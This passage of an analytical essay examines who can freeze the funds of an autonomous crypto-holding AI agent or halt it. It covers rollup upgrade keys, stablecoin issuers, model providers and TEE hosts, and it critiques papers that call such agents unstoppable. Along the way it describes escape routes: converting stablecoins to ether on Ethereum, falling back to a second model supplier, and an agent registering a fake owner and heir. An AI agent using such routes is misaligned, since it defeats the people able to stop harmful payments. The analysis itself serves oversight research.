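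Base needs a closer look, because nobody is known to have taken money there in this way. Circle can freeze the $50,000 whatever Base's keyholders do, so the question is whether the upgrade keys offer a second route. L2BEAT's profile suggests that they do:

1. OptimismPortal, the contract on Ethereum that lets users get around Base's sequencer, is upgradeable. Three of the six signers on Coinbase's committee and eight of the eleven on the Security Council can together replace its code.
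2. The replacement takes effect without a delay. When the two committees approved a change to Base's proof system in June 2026, it was in force 43 minutes after the second approval.
3. Base's nodes read deposits from this contract and carry them out as transactions from the sender named in them. New code could name the agent as the sender of a transaction that transfers its USDC to another address.
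4. The committees could then restore the old code.

Base's design and what Arbitrum's council did make it fairly safe to infer that the third step would work. The step would also work on ether, so the agent wouldn't escape Base's keyholders by swapping its USDC for ether.

A court might find this route harder to use than a freeze by Circle. Coinbase can't upgrade the contract without the council, and the council can't propose an upgrade itself. A US court could order Coinbase to sign, but L2BEAT places only five of the council's members in the United States, so at least three members elsewhere would also have to sign.

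Tether can block the lending pool without anyone's agreement, but doing so would freeze $499 of other depositors' money for every dollar of the agent's. Blocking only the agent's address wouldn't be enough, because this pool lets depositors withdraw to a different address. If it didn't, this $10,000 would be in the same category as the $60,000.

These parties might not bother to act over so little money. The ether that Arbitrum's council took in April was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block, which is roughly 7,000 times the agent's balance on Arbitrum.

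The totals also hold only while the agent leaves its money where it is. If it swapped its USDC for ether on Base, Circle could no longer freeze the money. Moving that ether to Ethereum by Base's official route could take about five and a half days if the sequencer ignored the agent. Coinbase can also pause such withdrawals on its own, for up to about three months. Another company's bridge could be much faster if it had enough ether available on Ethereum. Once everything was in ether on Ethereum, the amount that issuers and rollup keyholders could reach would fall from $60,000 to zero.

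### One company can halt all the spending

Now suppose the agent rents its model from one company. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that a company hosting a model can halt an agent instantly by banning its account. All $100,000 would stay where it was, including the $30,000 in ether on Ethereum, but the agent could no longer decide to spend any of it.

The model company can stop all of the agent's spending, but it can't freeze or seize any of the money. Circle can freeze half of the money, but it can't stop the agent from paying in ether. Someone who wants to prevent the next harmful payment should probably contact the model company first, while someone who wants to repay victims needs one of the parties in the table.

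How long the halt lasts depends on the agent's software. If the software is set to use only this company's model, the halt lasts until somebody changes the settings. If the software automatically switches to a second supplier, the halt may last a few seconds. In either case, suppliers could still collect any payments the agent had already authorised.

### "By design" and its exceptions

Marino and Juels write that the controls banks use, such as halting a payment or freezing an account, are not viable on a blockchain "by design". In an earlier version of their paper, they also wrote that accounts "can never be frozen", but in the current version they qualify this with "generally".

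The claim rests on the private key and on the consensus rules of a large chain. It describes well the $30,000 that the invented agent holds in ether on Ethereum. The exceptions that Marino and Juels list, such as freezes by stablecoin issuers, cover much of the rest. Their list omits a rollup's upgrade keys, which alone can affect $60,000 in the example.

The paper treats stablecoins both as a way around controls and as a control. An agent that pays in stablecoins may never need an exchange that checks its identity, which weakens control at the payment-services layer. Using stablecoins also strengthens control at the token layer, because the agent's money now has an issuer that may be able to freeze it.

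Some of their other statements are too strong. They write that when an agent steals from a contract or sends money to the wrong address, "no entity will have the power to undo it". Arbitrum's council couldn't erase the KelpDAO theft from the ledger, but it took about a quarter of the money from the thief. They also suggest that nobody could take down an agent in a decentralised TEE, even in principle. But the owner of a TEE can unplug it, so the agent would need several independent hosts.

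The safeguards that Marino and Juels propose support a narrower and more accurate claim than their own: an immutable contract has no emergency control unless somebody built one in beforehand. They call for research on spending limits, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts that agents create. They also suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check in an app, before an unusual payment goes through. These safeguards would be pointless if control were impossible by design. Marino and Juels note that many of them have to be in place before an agent gets access to a blockchain.

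Their argument about anonymity doesn't depend on the claim that the agent is unstoppable. If investigators can't tell which addresses belong to a harmful agent, it keeps running even if someone at every layer has the power to stop it. Calling such an agent "unstoppable" understates the problem, because it draws attention to missing controls when investigators may not know which addresses to use their existing controls on.

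### What builders say about their own agents

Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks. They found participants by contacting known developers and asking for referrals. The interviews are good evidence of what these builders wanted and how they set up their agents, but they don't show whether anyone could stop one.

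Hu and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind are "designed to be unstoppable without external permission". They write that no higher power can shut such an agent down, and that it can run forever if it pays for its computing in cryptocurrency. In comparing decentralised agents with centralised ones, they write that decentralised agents lack a kill switch "by default".

Several of the builders they interviewed described agents that somebody could stop:

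- One had added a kill switch to Spore.fun. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the TEE server stops running that agent. A large holder might therefore be able to stop it by selling.
- Another expected most present-day agents to collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to online services.
- A third observed that neither the models nor the logic connecting them is on the blockchain, and that the agents interact with people through centralised platforms.
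- A fourth, discussing a token that someone else had launched, said that "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

The conclusion that an agent is unstoppable depends mostly on the private key and the TEE. One participant said that the developers of their agent, which runs in a TEE, couldn't get into its email or X account. But the same participant described a system in which a single key, several signatures or a members' vote can control the agent's updates and execution. Whoever holds that control may be able to replace the program, even if they can't read its secrets.

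"No by default" is therefore a reasonable description of a bare TEE, which has no remote off switch unless a developer adds one. It describes Spore.fun poorly, and it doesn't account for the machine's owner, who can stop the program without a built-in switch.

In the interviews, one developer said that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down permanently. To rule out a restart, investigators would have to know where every copy of the agent's key, records and program is.

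### When the owner is dead

Two papers from August 2026 are about agents that outlive their owners. Hu and Fangting present a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. Hu and Long built a website where people draft instructions for an agent to carry out on their behalf after they die, then test those instructions in a simulation. The site has never activated an agent. Both papers are speculative design, so they can help identify weaknesses in possible rules, but they can't show how long a real agent would last.

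Hu and Fangting write that a harmful agent without an owner would have "no operator to subpoena and no kill switch to invoke". This claim relies on the contract and the chain, which don't change when the owner dies. But the owner is only one of the people who could stop the agent. Hu and Fangting mention that stablecoin issuers can freeze its money, websites can delist it and oracle operators can refuse to serve it. They call this quarantine because the agent still exists, but an agent that has to pay for its next decision would stop if the quarantine cut off its money or its data.

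An owner's death could even make an agent easier to stop, because owners also make repairs. If the company that supplies the model retires it, a living owner can choose a replacement. Without an owner, the agent stops unless its software can choose a replacement itself. Hu and Fangting expect models to change over an agent's lifetime, but they treat this mainly as a reason its behaviour would drift.

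The paper is more convincing about responsibility. In the last stage of its scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, registers an invented owner and names an heir that it controls. All the paperwork is in order, and ownership of the agent passes to that heir. An entry in a registry of owners would therefore be weak evidence that a real person could stop the agent.

Hu and Long claim more than their design supports. They write that once the agent is active, "no relative, court, or platform can rewrite or intervene", but their specification includes a function for ending the agent. The owner can arrange in advance for a court's statement, a community vote or the signatures of several descendants to trigger it. People the owner hasn't authorised can't use this function, but they could still stop the agent indirectly if they ran its machines, because it becomes dormant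 if its operator disappears. Anyone who has its memories and suitable hardware can then revive it for a rising bounty.

They also describe blockchains as "unstoppable in practice while contingent in principle", because a chain lasts only as long as people maintain it. The description seems to fit Ethereum, but not an agent with one host.

To make an agent last, Hu and Long would let it spend only what its savings earn. At an assumed return of 4% a year, $100,000 would yield about $11 a day. A machine that costs $36 a day would need savings of about $330,000. The return also has to come from a source such as a lending pool, which adds another contract and perhaps an issuer to check.

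Hu and Long cite Spore.fun as evidence that such agents already exist, and describe its agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them". This is hard to reconcile with the kill switch that one of Spore.fun's builders described to Hu, Liu and Rong. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote all three works, and both August papers cite the interview study, so the works aren't independent and their agreement adds little evidence.

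### Replacement wording

These replacements assume that someone has checked the relevant records. The second describes the invented agent with $100,000. The third describes an agent like Costanza, which has no fixed host.

| Common claim | Replacement | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| "The contract is immutable, so nobody controls the money." | "No key holder can edit this contract. It holds only ether on Ethereum, and only the agent's key can withdraw it." | That no function lets an owner pause or withdraw, and that withdrawals don't rely on a contract somebody can change |
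| "Nobody can freeze the agent's funds." | "On 1 December 2026, no company or committee could freeze the agent's $30,000 in ether on Ethereum. Circle, Tether or the keyholders of a rollup could freeze the other $70,000." | Where each part of the money is on that date, and who else has the key |
| "Nobody can shut the agent down." | "The builder cannot switch the agent off. It will stop if its money runs out, no host takes the work or the contract rejects the hosts' proofs." | That the builder has no power over the list of accepted machines and holds no other key that could halt the agent |

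The claim in the last row is false for the agent that rents its model from one company, because that company can halt all new spending decisions by closing one account.

The opposite claim, "we can switch it off at any time", needs the same care. If a company controls the only machine known to run the agent and has tested the off switch, it could say: "Within a minute, we can stop this copy from making new decisions. Contracts it has deployed and copies we don't know about may keep running, and people it has paid may keep working."
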